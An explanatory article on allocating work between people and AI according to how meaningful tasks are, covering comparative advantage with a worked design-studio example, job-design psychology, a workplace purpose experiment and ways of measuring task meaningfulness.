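# Dividing work between people and AI by how meaningful it is

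## What would dividing work by meaningfulness change?

Meaning-based allocation is any rule for dividing work between people and artificial intelligence (AI) that gives weight to how meaningful a task is to the person who might do it. Meaningfulness is how far a worker experiences a task or job as worthwhile, significant or purposeful. Economists usually expect work to be divided by comparative advantage instead, with each task going to whichever party gives up the least other output by doing it. The two principles often divide work the same way, but they differ when an AI can more cheaply produce something that people like to make.

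In 1973 the economist Herbert Simon, writing about information technology at work, asked whether there should be "a deliberate sacrifice of effectiveness and efficiency" to make work rewarding and enjoyable. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) quote Simon's question in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* and asked 800 people a version of it. Answering it requires first calculating the size of the sacrifice, which depends on what else the worker and the machine could have been doing.

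### Comparative advantage in a design studio

Suppose a studio has one designer, who works 8 hours a day, and 2 hours a day of machine time. In an hour, the designer can make 1 sketch or 2 invoices, and the AI can make 10 of either. The AI is faster at both, so it has what economists call an absolute advantage in both. Speed alone doesn't determine who should do what, because an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. In the time the designer takes to make a sketch, she could make 2 invoices, while the AI could make only 1 in the time it takes to make a sketch. The AI therefore has the comparative advantage in sketches. The designer has the comparative advantage in invoices, because she gives up half a sketch to make one, while the AI gives up a whole sketch. If each specialises accordingly, the studio gets 20 sketches and 16 invoices a day.

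The same logic applies between people. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football, because time spent knitting would cost him a footballer's income.

If the designer does the sketching instead, she makes 8 sketches in 8 hours. To keep the total at 20, the AI spends 1.2 hours making the other 12, then makes 8 invoices in its remaining 0.8 hours. The studio still gets 20 sketches but only 8 invoices, half as many as before. If an invoice is worth $10, the change costs $80 a day, or $10 for each hour the designer spends sketching. It raises total welfare only if an hour of sketching is worth at least $10 more to her than an hour of invoicing. This figure depends on her sketches being as good as the AI's, the studio having a use for all 16 invoices, and machine time being scarce,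 which cheaper AI could change.

According to an essay on Econlib, people are limited by time and AI by computing power. As long as computing power is scarce and has other valuable uses, it makes sense to leave some tasks to people even if machines could do every one of them better. But Susskind grants that those tasks might not pay enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) add in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and is about how best to employ them, whereas an employer can choose to hire no one, and will if a machine does the job for less than it costs a person to live.

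### Four rules for allocating a task

Let c_H be the opportunity cost of a person doing one unit of a task, and c_A the opportunity cost of the AI doing it. Let m be the meaning of that unit to the person, measured in money, beyond what she would get from her alternative task. For a sketch in the studio, c_H is $20 (2 invoices) and c_A is $10 (1 invoice). The designer makes one sketch an hour, so m is also the value she places on an hour of sketching.

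The table applies four rules to two designers, one who values sketching at $6 an hour and one who values it at $15. Sketches stay at 20 a day in every case. Gains and losses are relative to the lowest-cost division and include the meaning the designer gets from the work as well as the studio's output.

| Rule | Who does the task | Result if m = $6 | Result if m = $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | A person if c_H < c_A | No sketching by the designer; 16 invoices | No sketching by the designer; 16 invoices |
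| Cost net of meaning | A person if c_H − m < c_A | No sketching by the designer; 16 invoices | 8 hours of sketching; 8 invoices; gain of $40 |
| Meaning first | People take tasks in descending order of m until their hours run out | 8 hours of sketching; 8 invoices; loss of $32 | 8 hours of sketching; 8 invoices; gain of $40 |
| Meaning floor | Whoever keeps total cost lowest, subject to Σm ≥ M (here M = $18 a day) | 3 hours of sketching; 13 invoices; loss of $12 | 1.2 hours of sketching; 14.8 invoices; gain of $6 |

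The lowest-cost way to divide work is by comparative advantage, which does not depend on m, the value of the work's meaning. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) models the labor market this way, assigning every task to the lower-cost producer. Subtracting m from the person's cost changes the division only when m exceeds c_H − c_A, the $10 gap between the designer's cost and the machine's. If m is $6, the designer's net cost is $14 a sketch, still above the machine's $10. If m is $15, her net cost is $5, which is below the machine's, so she should sketch all day.

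Under the meaning-first rule she sketches all day in either case. She would do so even if m were $1, and the studio would then give up $80 of invoices for $8 of meaning. The rule's practical advantage is that it needs only a ranking of tasks, which an employer could get by asking, whereas weighing meaning against cost requires putting a price on meaning. The floor limits the damage a bad ranking can do, but it can also end meaningful work too early. The designer who values sketching at $15 an hour reaches her $18 after 72 minutes, and the AI takes over the rest even though every further hour would be worth more to her than it cost.

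When people play the manager, their choices look most like cost net of meaning, because they trade accuracy against the worker's enjoyment. Collins and colleagues gave each participant 63 "special projects" to assign to either a human worker or an AI. Participants saw how accurate the human would be compared with the AI, and how much the human would enjoy each project compared with their usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. Among the first 200 participants, about 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy, so a person would get a project over an AI that was 10 points more accurate if their enjoyment rating was at least 35. Dislike counted for more than enjoyment, with 3 points of dislike offsetting one point of accuracy, compared with 4 points of enjoyment. The researchers varied the stakes with another 600 participants, and the enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy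 rose from about 3 points at low stakes to 4 at medium and 6 at high. That fits a manager who weighs accuracy against enjoyment, since errors matter more when the stakes are higher, whereas the stakes would not affect a manager following a meaning-first rule.

We can learn little about the size of m from the experiment, because it measured enjoyment rather than meaningfulness, used points on a slider instead of dollars, and had participants give up an imaginary company's accuracy and none of their own pay. The researchers also gave the choices to 21 language models, since software may increasingly assign the work. Most of the models gave enjoyment some weight, but 11 almost never put it ahead of accuracy when the stakes were high.

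### What the disagreement is about

Subtracting m from the cost of human work is ordinary economic efficiency with amenities counted. An amenity is any feature of a job, other than pay, that workers value. Korinek and Juelfs model a planner who decides who should keep working as machines improve. The planner keeps people at work if their productivity or their enjoyment of the work is high enough, and first phases out those who have little of either. Above a certain level of enjoyment, a person should keep working even if her output is worth nothing. Korinek and Juelfs also allow for someone who values the meaning of her job so highly that no amount of consumption could make up for losing it. For that person m has no upper limit, and counting amenities gives the same result as putting meaning first.

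An economist with no special sympathy for meaningful work could accept the net-cost rule and still doubt that anyone needs to enforce it. Part of the dispute is over whether markets already do. If the designer would take $10 an hour less in return for doing the sketching (a compensating differential), the studio's owner loses nothing by letting her do it. Two models by Gans (2026) suggest that such bargains can fail. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* shows that under hourly contracts an employer can require a minimum time on a task but cannot hold workers below the amount they would do willingly, which gives the employer a motive to automate the tasks they like. *Replaceable but Employed*, which presents the companion model, finds that inventing a machine can be profitable even when the meaning it removes makes the invention a net loss to society.

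The other part of the dispute is whether meaning deserves more weight than workers would pay for. One argument that it does comes from economics. Work can have externalities, which are effects on people other than the one deciding. Korinek and Juelfs give social connections and political stability as examples. People can also misjudge what work does for them, like someone who spends their days lonely and adrift but would be happier with a job and a timetable. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, the right subsidy for a person's work equals the benefit to others plus any benefit to herself that she overlooks. If an hour of sketching is worth $6 to the designer and another $5 to her colleagues, the total is $11, and she should sketch after all.

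A meaning floor could also be defended on grounds of justice. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'* that a just system of production shares the benefits and burdens of work in a way that reflects people's standing as moral equals. This view could support a meaning floor even where, as in the table, the floor costs $30 and gives the designer meaning she values at only $18. But the argument from justice would then have to justify the $12 shortfall. Cassar and Meier point to evidence that not everyone cares about having a meaningful job, and a worker who doesn't might reasonably ask for the $30 instead. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that in the long run society would do better to find other ways to provide the benefits of work beyond its output.

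### Tasks, jobs and three uses of AI

The studio example assumes that a manager can reassign sketching and invoicing separately. A task is a unit of work with its own result, such as a finished layout. A job is a bundle of tasks, and some bundles are hard to split up. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu observe that labor markets price jobs rather than tasks. The designer earns a salary, with no separate market rate for the hour she spends on a logo.

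Automating a task is different from assisting with it or replacing a job. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate the difference between assistance and automation with an electrician's tools. An electric cable stripper makes the electrician quicker at a task she still does, while a robot that installs cable takes over the task. They note that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed the word processor but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Assistance may leave at least part of a task's meaning with the worker, while automation removes that meaning, although the worker may get something better to do.

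Giving some of a job's tasks to AI need not replace the job. MIT Sloan's *What is task reallocation?* summarises research finding that a company tends to employ a smaller share of its people in a role when AI can do most of the role's tasks, but that hiring may rise when AI can do only a few. Accountants at firms that adopted AI-based software moved about 9% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks. Wong describes a larger shift at IKEA, where a chatbot came to resolve roughly 47% of customer inquiries and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants. The consultations brought in roughly €1.3 billion. Wong attributes this division of work to AI's training data, which contains no first-hand experience of working out a room with a client. The new work may well have been more meaningful too, but Wong does not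 give that as a reason.

A job can also survive while losing its best part, a loss that counting jobs would miss. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) contrasts ride-hailing, where technology removed the expertise but not the drivers, with accounting, where it removed the supporting tasks and left the expertise.

Using AI also creates work. In the model in *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026), instructing an AI and reviewing its output take up the worker's own time, so the tool is worth using only if an hour of supervision yields more than she could produce in that hour herself, and if the output is what her job needs. If the designer had needed an hour to check each machine hour of sketches, the lowest-cost division would have produced 12 invoices instead of 16, and she would have spent a quarter of her day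 on checking, which may itself be low in meaningfulness.

The need to check an AI's work can even override comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If an AI fetches, analyses and drafts in one run, each output goes unchecked into the next step, and she checks only the draft. Doing the analysis herself would break up the run and add another check, so the firm may leave it with the AI even if she is cheaper for that step alone. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people use AI, where similar steps are more likely to go to the AI when neighboring steps do too. If the analysis is the part of the job she cares about, letting her keep it costs the firm more than comparing her speed with the AI's would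 suggest.

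## What makes work meaningful, and how much can workers change it themselves?

In the studio example, an hour of sketching was worth an extra $6 or $15 to the designer, whatever else her job contained. Psychologists who study work usually look for meaning in the whole job instead, and some look for it in the worker. If they are right, giving one task to an AI can change how the remaining tasks feel. A worker can also sometimes make her job more meaningful without handing off or taking on any tasks.

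### How one lost task can lower the whole job

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, proposed the job characteristics model, which links a worker's motivation to five features of her job:

- Skill variety is how many different skills and activities the job requires.
- Task identity is how far the worker completes a whole piece of work, from beginning to visible end.
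- Task significance is how much the job affects other people's lives or work.
- Autonomy is her freedom to schedule the work and choose how to do it.
- Feedback is how clearly the work itself shows her how well she is doing.

In the model, skill variety, task identity and task significance make a job feel meaningful. Someone who tightens nuts on aircraft brakes will probably find more meaning in it than someone who fills boxes with paper clips, even if the two jobs take similar skill. Autonomy makes a worker feel responsible for her results, and feedback lets her know what they are. Hackman and Oldham argued that people motivate themselves when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about. They combined the five features into a "motivating potential score":

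Score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Each feature gets a rating from 1 to 7, so the score runs from 1 to 343. Suppose the designer rates her job as in the first row below. The other rows show how her ratings might change when an AI takes one of her tasks.

| Arrangement | Skill variety | Task identity | Task significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score |
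|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sketches and invoices | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 150 |
| AI takes the invoices | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 140 |
| AI takes the sketches; she briefs it and chooses what to keep | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
| AI takes the sketches; she finishes whatever it produces | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |

Without the sketches, her work has less variety and she no longer sees a design through, which cuts the score from 150 to 90. If she also loses the power to decide what happens to the sketches, the score falls to 60. Autonomy affects the score so much because it multiplies everything else. A four-point fall in autonomy alone would have cut her original score from 150 to 50, compared with 110 for the same fall in skill variety.

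One weakness of the formula is that it has no term for whether the designer likes a task. In the second row, her score drops by 10 because her job has less variety without the invoices, even though she may be delighted to get rid of them.

Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 different jobs. The more meaningful employees found their work, the more satisfied and motivated they tended to be, with a correlation of 0.64 in both cases (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Managers' ratings of employees' performance had a correlation of only 0.13 with meaningfulness and 0.24 with the full score. The higher figures may be partly due to the method, since employees described their jobs and their feelings in the same questionnaire. Task identity barely predicted meaningfulness once the researchers took the other features into account, so the formula may give it too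 much weight.

A new computer system provided a better test. Hackman, Pearce and Wolfe (1978), in *Effects of Changes in Job Characteristics on Work Attitudes and Behaviors*, surveyed clerks at a large bank before and after it moved its records from cards to computer tape in 1974. Managers redesigned the clerks' jobs purely to suit the technology. Many of the new jobs consisted of preparing data for the tapes or checking it for errors, similar to the preparation and checking work that AI now creates.

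The researchers compared 22 groups of clerks who had shared a job before the change and still shared one after it. Scores rose for 5 groups, by a median of 72 points, and fell for 12, by a median of 43. On a seven-point scale, motivation rose by 0.69 among clerks whose jobs had become richer and fell by 0.62 among those whose jobs had become poorer. The samples were small, with 10 clerks in richer jobs and 25 in poorer ones. But a general change of mood is an unlikely explanation, because the same technology had made some jobs richer and others poorer, and satisfaction with pay, supervisors and colleagues did not follow the score.

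Among clerks with little desire for personal growth, performance tended to improve when their jobs became simpler and to worsen when they became more complex. Clerks who wanted to grow showed the opposite pattern, but they were absent more often after their jobs improved, which Hackman and colleagues could not explain. The researchers had expected simpler work to reduce people's desire for growth, but they found no sign of this about six months after the change. An employer who wants to match tasks to people would therefore have to know what each person wants, and could not infer it from how dull that person's current job is.

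### Relationships, respect and "bullshit jobs"

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan based self-determination theory on people's needs rather than the features of jobs. The three needs are autonomy, competence (being good at what you do) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). According to Columbia Business School, Cassar and Meier include all three in their account of meaningful work, along with the workplace's mission.

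Hackman and Oldham's formula includes autonomy and covers part of competence through skill variety and feedback, but it leaves out relatedness. If the designer used to work out ideas with a colleague and now does so with an AI, she could keep all her tasks and a score of 150 but find the job less meaningful.

Some evidence on relatedness comes from a dispute about pointless work. In a 2013 essay and a 2018 book, the anthropologist David Graeber argued that a large and growing share of workers have "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing them cannot justify. He cited polls in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world and 40% of Dutch workers said their job was not meaningful. He also counted much of the emailing, administration and meetings in other office jobs as pointless, and concluded that society could do without at least half of all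 work. If he was right, dividing work by meaningfulness would be easy. AI could do the pointless half, or nobody would need to do it, and workers would lose little they valued except their pay.

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, checked Graeber's claims against a survey of nearly 30,000 employees in the European Union. In 2015 only 4.8% said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, down from more than 7% in 2005. The figure was 1.9% for business and administration professionals, compared with 9.7% for refuse collectors and similar workers and 15.2% for labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Graeber had instead expected to find pointless jobs in offices, especially in finance, law and administration. Among British workers under 30, graduates were half as likely as non-graduates to feel their work was useless, although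 he had blamed student debt for pushing graduates into pointless jobs.

Much of the gap between 4.8% and 37% probably comes from the wording of the questions. A hairdresser can feel useful to her customers without claiming to make a meaningful contribution to the world. Soffia and colleagues also used a generous definition, counting a job as useful if the worker felt useful even "sometimes". Still, other researchers' estimates are much closer to theirs than to Graeber's. Using data from 37 countries, the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent found that 8% of workers, and 10% of those in Britain, disagreed that their job was useful to society.

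Graeber's claim that pointless work harms people has better support. British workers who felt useless averaged 49 on a wellbeing index, compared with 65 for those who felt useful. In comments published by the University of Cambridge, Burchell credited Graeber with making that connection. However, the survey cannot rule out that poor mental health leads people to underrate their work.

Soffia and colleagues measured how strongly the feeling of doing useful work correlates with nearly 60 other features of people's jobs. The strongest correlation, at 0.32, was with having a boss who respects you as a person, followed by being able to apply your own ideas. Having enough time and getting help from colleagues also ranked high. They concluded that bad management can keep people from seeing the value of their work. However, the correlations are moderate, and people who feel useless may also judge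 their bosses more harshly. Dur and van Lent found no link with the quality of management when they compared countries, but national averages are a poor measure of how individual bosses behave.

The management researchers Catherine Bailey and Adrian Madden found in 2016 that managers can destroy the meaning people find in their work, for instance by taking them for granted, treating them unfairly or overriding their judgement. They also found that this sense of meaning comes and goes, often appearing when people complete something and celebrate it. Both findings make it harder to judge how meaningful work is from the task alone. An AI system that overruled the designer's judgement might spoil sketching for her even if she still did the drawing herself. And if a labourer feels useless because his supervisor treats him with contempt, automating his work would eliminate his job without changing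 how the supervisor behaves.

### Job crafting

Workers sometimes improve their own jobs. In 2001 the organisational researchers Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton introduced the term job crafting for the changes workers make to their tasks, their relationships at work or how they see the job. In their best-known example, some hospital cleaners saw themselves as helping patients to recover and did small things for patients and visitors that weren't part of their official duties.

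The designer could craft her tasks by offering to illustrate the studio's proposals. She could change her relationships by joining meetings with clients, or come to see invoicing as what keeps a small studio independent. AI might give her more room for such changes if it saved her time and she could decide how to use it. She would have less room if she had to finish whatever the software produced, at the software's pace.

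Surveys can't easily show whether crafting makes work more meaningful, because people who already care about their jobs may be the ones who craft them. Experiments avoid this problem. *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory study that varied what happened to the Lego figures people assembled, with large effects on how much and how well they worked. In another experiment, researchers paid people online to label images of cells and told only some of them that they were helping to identify tumors.

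Those experiments changed what people knew about the results of their work. Ashraf and colleagues were more interested in how people see the work itself, and give the example of a research assistant cleaning data. Learning how someone will use the data may help him, but if he thinks of himself as a researcher and has the freedom to explore, each variable can become a discovery.

### The "Meaning at Work" experiment

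To test this idea, Ashraf and colleagues studied a consumer goods multinational with about 124,000 employees. In 2017 the company had started a programme called Discover Your Purpose, which draws on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's theory that people's main motivation is the search for meaning. Participants spend two weeks on readings and exercises and then attend a one-day workshop. In small groups, they tell stories about what they loved doing as children, a challenge that shaped them, an interest outside work and a time when they succeeded. They look for what the stories have in common and turn it into a one-line statement of purpose.

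The company's head of human resources chose "to be a firework artist" as his purpose. He had loved fireworks as a child, and he thought coordinating many small explosions was like coordinating many creative employees. Participants then consider whether they can pursue their purpose in their current job, and they may conclude that they can't.

The workshop may encourage people to craft their jobs, though it doesn't tell them how. Ashraf and colleagues imagine two administrative assistants. One loves order and might design better filing systems, while the other cares about fairness and might raise the concerns of coworkers who are afraid to speak up.

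The experiment covered 2,976 entry-level white-collar employees in 14 countries. The researchers randomly invited half of them and tracked everyone for two years. About 65% of those invited attended. The table shows the effect of being invited separately from the estimated effect of attending, which is larger.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of an invitation | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
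| Left the company within a year | 13.2% | +2.8 percentage points | +5.1 percentage points |
| Performed below the expected standard | 10.4% (before the experiment) | −2.6 percentage points | −5.3 percentage points |
| Received a bonus | 75.8% (before the experiment) | +3.4 percentage points | +6.7 percentage points |
| Meaning, survey index | n/a | +0.08 standard deviations | +0.11 standard deviations |
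| Job satisfaction, survey index | n/a | +0.17 standard deviations | +0.23 standard deviations |

The rise in departures appeared about three months after the invitations and was still there after 16 months. The control group had not caught up by then, as it would have if the workshop had only sped up departures that were coming anyway. About half of the fall in poor performance came from weak performers leaving, and half from people who stayed and improved. The best performers changed little, whereas performance pay usually has its largest effect on them. Fixed pay did not change. Bonuses rose, but about two thirds of the increase came from the departure of people who had not been earning them.

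Ashraf and colleagues explain these results with a model in which meaning makes effort less of a burden. For a worker who puts in effort e, the cost of that effort to her is

e² / (2(1 + λv))

where v is how much meaning the job has for her purpose and λ (lambda) is how clearly she sees it. The workshop raises λ. If the job suits her, effort now costs her less and she works harder. But she also sees more clearly what another job could offer. In the model, she stays in a job with less meaning only if its fixed pay exceeds the other job's by at least

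λθ²(v_other − v_current) / 8

where θ (theta) is her ability. If λ doubles, so does the extra pay needed to keep her.

The model predicts that people who are well paid for work they find meaningless will be among those who leave. The data fit this prediction. In the control group, employees who found less meaning in their work tended to earn more, as they would if the company had to pay extra to keep them. The relationship was flatter among those who had received an invitation, as it would be if some of the well-paid employees who found little meaning in their work had left. The difference was only just statistically significant.

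The gains in meaning were modest, and fewer than half of the employees answered the survey. The average may also have risen partly because people who found little meaning in the job had left. On the separate questions, attending the workshop raised meaning outside work by 0.34 standard deviations, about twice the increase for meaning at work. Ashraf and colleagues compare the workshop to training that employees can use in another job. The workshop also seemed to make men's and women's priorities more alike, and there was weak evidence that more men took parental leave.

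The researchers put the cost to the company at about $1,119 per participant, mostly for replacing people who left. They estimated a return of 3.8% if the improvement in performance lasted one year and 72% if it lasted two. The workshop led some employees to leave, but the company would have thought it helped keep staff if it had looked only at employees outside the experiment, who chose for themselves whether to attend. Those who attended were 7 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than those who didn't, because more committed employees were keener to sign up.

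The results may not carry over to every workplace. Chicago Booth Review's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* (2026) describes two conditions that Virginia Minni, one of the researchers, considers critical. The company's leaders already accepted the search for meaning as a good reason to change jobs, and the company promised not to exploit what employees revealed or cut the pay of those who became more productive. The participants were also office workers, and the company's blue-collar workers, about 55,000 people who are mostly machine operators, may have less freedom to reshape what they do.

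### Consequences for dividing work with AI

The allocation rules in the studio example calculated total meaning by adding up the meaning of each hour. If the job characteristics model is even roughly right, that total can be misleading, because the value of one task depends on the rest of the job. When the AI took over the sketches, the designer's score fell by 60 points if she directed the work and by 90 if she didn't. The studio could recover the 30-point difference by letting her decide what to keep, even if the AI still made all the sketches.

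Job crafting can change which division of work is best. The m in those rules is the extra value the designer gets from sketching compared with invoicing, so it shrinks if she starts to find invoicing more meaningful. For the designer with an m of $15, sketching all day brought a net benefit of $40. Suppose she comes to see invoicing differently, and each hour of it is worth $6 more to her. Her m falls to $9 an hour, less than the $10 an hour that her sketching costs the studio. It is now better for her to do the invoices and for the AI to sketch, which brings a net benefit of $48 with no loss of output.

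The designer would still rather sketch, because a day of sketching gives her $120 of extra meaning and doing the invoices gives her $48. An employer could still prefer to change how workers see a dull task, even when the workers would gain more from keeping a task they love, because the studio keeps the $80 of invoices it would otherwise have given up. At the multinational, employees shared in the gains through higher bonuses, and those who decided the job was wrong for them could look for another. But a designer whose skills were losing value everywhere because of AI might not find a better job.

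## Can the meaningfulness of a single task be measured?

Three of the four rules in the studio example depend on knowing how the designer feels about sketching compared with invoicing. Researchers have measured how people feel about whole jobs since at least the 1970s, but they have only recently started asking about individual tasks, and people can feel differently about a task than about the job it belongs to. *Sweeping the Floor or Putting a Man on the Moon* (Both-Nwabuwe, Dijkstra and Beersma, 2017) begins with the story of a janitor at NASA who told President Kennedy that he was helping to put a man on the moon. The janitor might have given his job top marks but rated sweeping lower.

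### Scales for whole jobs

Both-Nwabuwe and colleagues found 14 definitions of meaningful work in the research literature, some of them circular. They also noticed that researchers rarely define "work", so the word can refer to a task, a job or a whole career.

The most widely used scale is the Work and Meaning Inventory. *Work as Meaning Inventory* (Steger, Dik and Duffy, 2012) lists its ten statements, and people rate how far they agree with each one. Four statements are about whether the work is meaningful ("I have found a meaningful career"), three are about whether it helps people make sense of themselves and the world ("My work helps me better understand myself"), and three are about whether it benefits others ("The work I do serves a greater purpose"). Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for these three parts in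 a sample of 370 university employees. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually accept 0.7 or more.

The Comprehensive Meaningful Work Scale, by Marjolein Lips-Wiersma and Sarah Wright, is longer, at 28 items, and focuses on where meaning might come from. The Map of Meaning's *Measuring the Meaning of Meaningful Work* lists the sources as developing the inner self, unity with others, serving others and expressing one's full potential. Alpha for the scale's parts ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 among 275 people. Their scores correlated at 0.69 with the meaning section of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire, a workplace survey that includes the more direct question "Is your work meaningful?" But the scores correlated about as strongly, at 0.71, with how engaged people felt in their work, so the scale may partly measure enthusiasm.

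A high alpha doesn't guarantee that people will give the same answers later. In *Assessing meaningful work among Hungarian employees*, Csordás, Matuszka and colleagues (2022) gave the Inventory to 2,498 workers and repeated it with 41 of them about two weeks later. Total scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.75, but scores for the statements about benefiting others correlated at only 0.48, although few people's jobs can have changed much in that time. A sample of 41 is too small to estimate these correlations precisely.

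Comparing groups of workers is also difficult. Answers to the Inventory fall into three groups in Turkey, Italy and Hungary, two in Poland and one in Brazil and Romania, so the same total may not mean the same thing in every country. *Meaningful work* (Lips-Wiersma, Wright and Dik, 2016) surveyed 1,683 workers and found that white-collar workers placed more importance than blue-collar workers on serving others and expressing their full potential. A total that weights every source of meaning equally will therefore suit some workers better than others.

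An employer couldn't simply reword these scales to cover tasks. Nobody finds a meaningful career in an invoice.

### Asking about yesterday's activities

The American Time Use Survey comes closer to measuring individual tasks. Interviewers phone people and go through everything they did the previous day. In the well-being module, they return to three activities chosen at random and ask how happy, sad, tired, stressed and in pain the person felt during each. They also ask how meaningful the person considered the activity, from 0 to 6. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Well-Being Module Microdata Files* cover 2010, 2012, 2013 and part of 2021. People have less to remember when they answer questions about particular events from the previous day than when they judge a job as a whole.

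*Finding meaning through work* (Bryce, 2018) analysed the first three rounds' answers from 20,055 people with jobs. The table shows some of the averages.

| Activity | Meaning (0–6) | Happiness (0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious and spiritual activities | 5.66 | 5.04 |
| Caring for household members | 5.17 | 4.76 |
| Volunteering | 5.16 | 4.79 |
| Work | 4.42 | 3.96 |
| Household activities | 4.13 | 4.15 |
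| Socialising, relaxing and leisure | 4.05 | 4.48 |
| Travelling | 3.97 | 4.37 |

People found work more meaningful than leisure but were less happy doing it. Lawyers found their work among the most meaningful of any occupation but were the least happy and most stressed while doing it. An employer who asked only what people enjoy, as Collins and colleagues did in their experiment, could therefore give AI tasks that workers dislike doing but would miss.

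People gave the highest possible score to nearly 40% of activities, so the ratings leave little room to distinguish a good task from a better one. Questions about usefulness have the same problem. In the British survey reported in *What Makes Work Meaningful*, three-quarters of employees consistently felt they were doing useful work.

The main limitation of Bryce's analysis for dividing work with AI is that it treats all work as one activity. Only 890 people, about 4% of the sample, were working during at least two of their three activities, and even their ratings can't show whether sketching is more meaningful than invoicing. But an employer could borrow the method by picking three half-hours from the designer's previous day and asking her to rate each. Comparing her ratings with one another would remove the effect of any tendency to score high or low. It would also suit the allocation rules,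 since m is a comparison between two tasks.

Such comparisons can change the results a great deal. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl (2018), in *The Changing (Dis-)Utility of Work*, used the same survey to score occupations. Men in farming, forestry and fishing rated their work as very meaningful, but the occupation scored quite low when the researchers compared those ratings with the same men's ratings of the rest of their day. The researchers warn that this method has its own problems, since a good job might also improve someone's evenings. Within a job, sketching could likewise make the invoicing that follows it more bearable, and the difference between the two ratings would then understate what sketching is worth.

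How people rate their activities is also only weakly related to how they rate their lives. In *The Measure Matters*, Dolan, Kudrna and Stone (2016) found that life ratings accounted for only 3% of the variation in how meaningful people found their activities, compared with 9% for happiness. Marketplace's *Why economists love the BLS American Time Use Survey* (2025) reported fears that budget cuts would end the survey.

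### A scale for single tasks

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work*, created a scale for rating tasks, based on Graeber's theory of bullshit jobs. They began with 10,131 tasks from O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, choosing complex tasks that people do mainly on computers. They recruited American workers online and kept only the tasks that at least three of them knew well. This left 202 workers and 171 tasks in 22 occupations. The workers gave 620 ratings, about three each.

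For each task, workers used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed that:

- the task feels pointless;
- nothing important would change if they stopped doing it;
- it does not contribute to their organisation's goals;
- they would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field;
- they do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or keep up appearances.

Ghia and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind people's answers, and found a single factor that explained 59.7% of the variation. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent answers are across statements, was 0.877. The five statements seem to measure much the same thing, so the researchers combined them into one score, which they call "perceived bullshitness". Tasks with low scores often involved making decisions or working with other people, such as planning fundraising events. Routine and administrative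 tasks, such as processing loan applications, tended to score high. Scores could also differ within a job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful.

The researchers also asked workers how much they would want an AI to do each task if it could do it completely. On a five-point scale, this desire rose by 0.39 points for each standard deviation increase in pointlessness (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same question, where one point is the difference between wanting AI to do small parts of a task and wanting it to do about half. Two tasks, one a standard deviation above average in pointlessness and the other a standard deviation below, would differ by 0.78 points, which is less than one step. Ghia and colleagues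 call the relationship strong, and it is clear on average, but a worker could easily still want to keep a task she finds fairly pointless.

Workers also thought that more pointless tasks needed less human involvement. A one-standard-deviation increase in pointlessness was associated with a drop of 0.216 points (0.13 to 0.30) on a five-point scale from an AI working alone to continuous human involvement. Ghia and colleagues conclude that the tasks people want to give away are also promising to automate. However, they measured how much human involvement workers thought AI needed, not what AI can do. Workers may also see less need to supervise pointless tasks because they care less about the results. For the most pointless tasks, workers preferred a fast, simple and decisive AI, and cared less about whether it was extremely precise or could explain itself.

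A more basic problem with using the scale to allocate work is that a task can be far from pointless without being meaningful to the person doing it. The designer would give invoicing a low score for pointlessness because she knows the studio would close if nobody sent invoices. She would give sketching a low score too, so the scale could easily miss the difference between the two tasks, even if sketching is worth $15 an hour more to her.

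### Could the scores decide who does what?

Alpha shows that each worker's five answers fit together, but not that different workers agree about a task. The 620 ratings average about 3.6 per task. If workers' scores for the same task typically differ from their average by one point on a five-point scale, a task's average score would have a margin of error of about one point in either direction. Cutting that margin to a quarter of a point would take about 62 raters per task. For all 10,131 tasks that Ghia and colleagues started with, that is roughly 628,000 ratings, about a thousand times as many as they collected.

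Adding more raters would not remove the disagreement, and some of it is useful. Ghia and colleagues adjusted their results for the task and the occupation. If the adjustment worked as they describe, the figure of 0.39 mostly reflects differences between people rating the same task, where those who found it more pointless were keener to hand it over. Averaging the ratings would hide those differences. A studio with one designer needs only her rating and would learn little from the average across designers.

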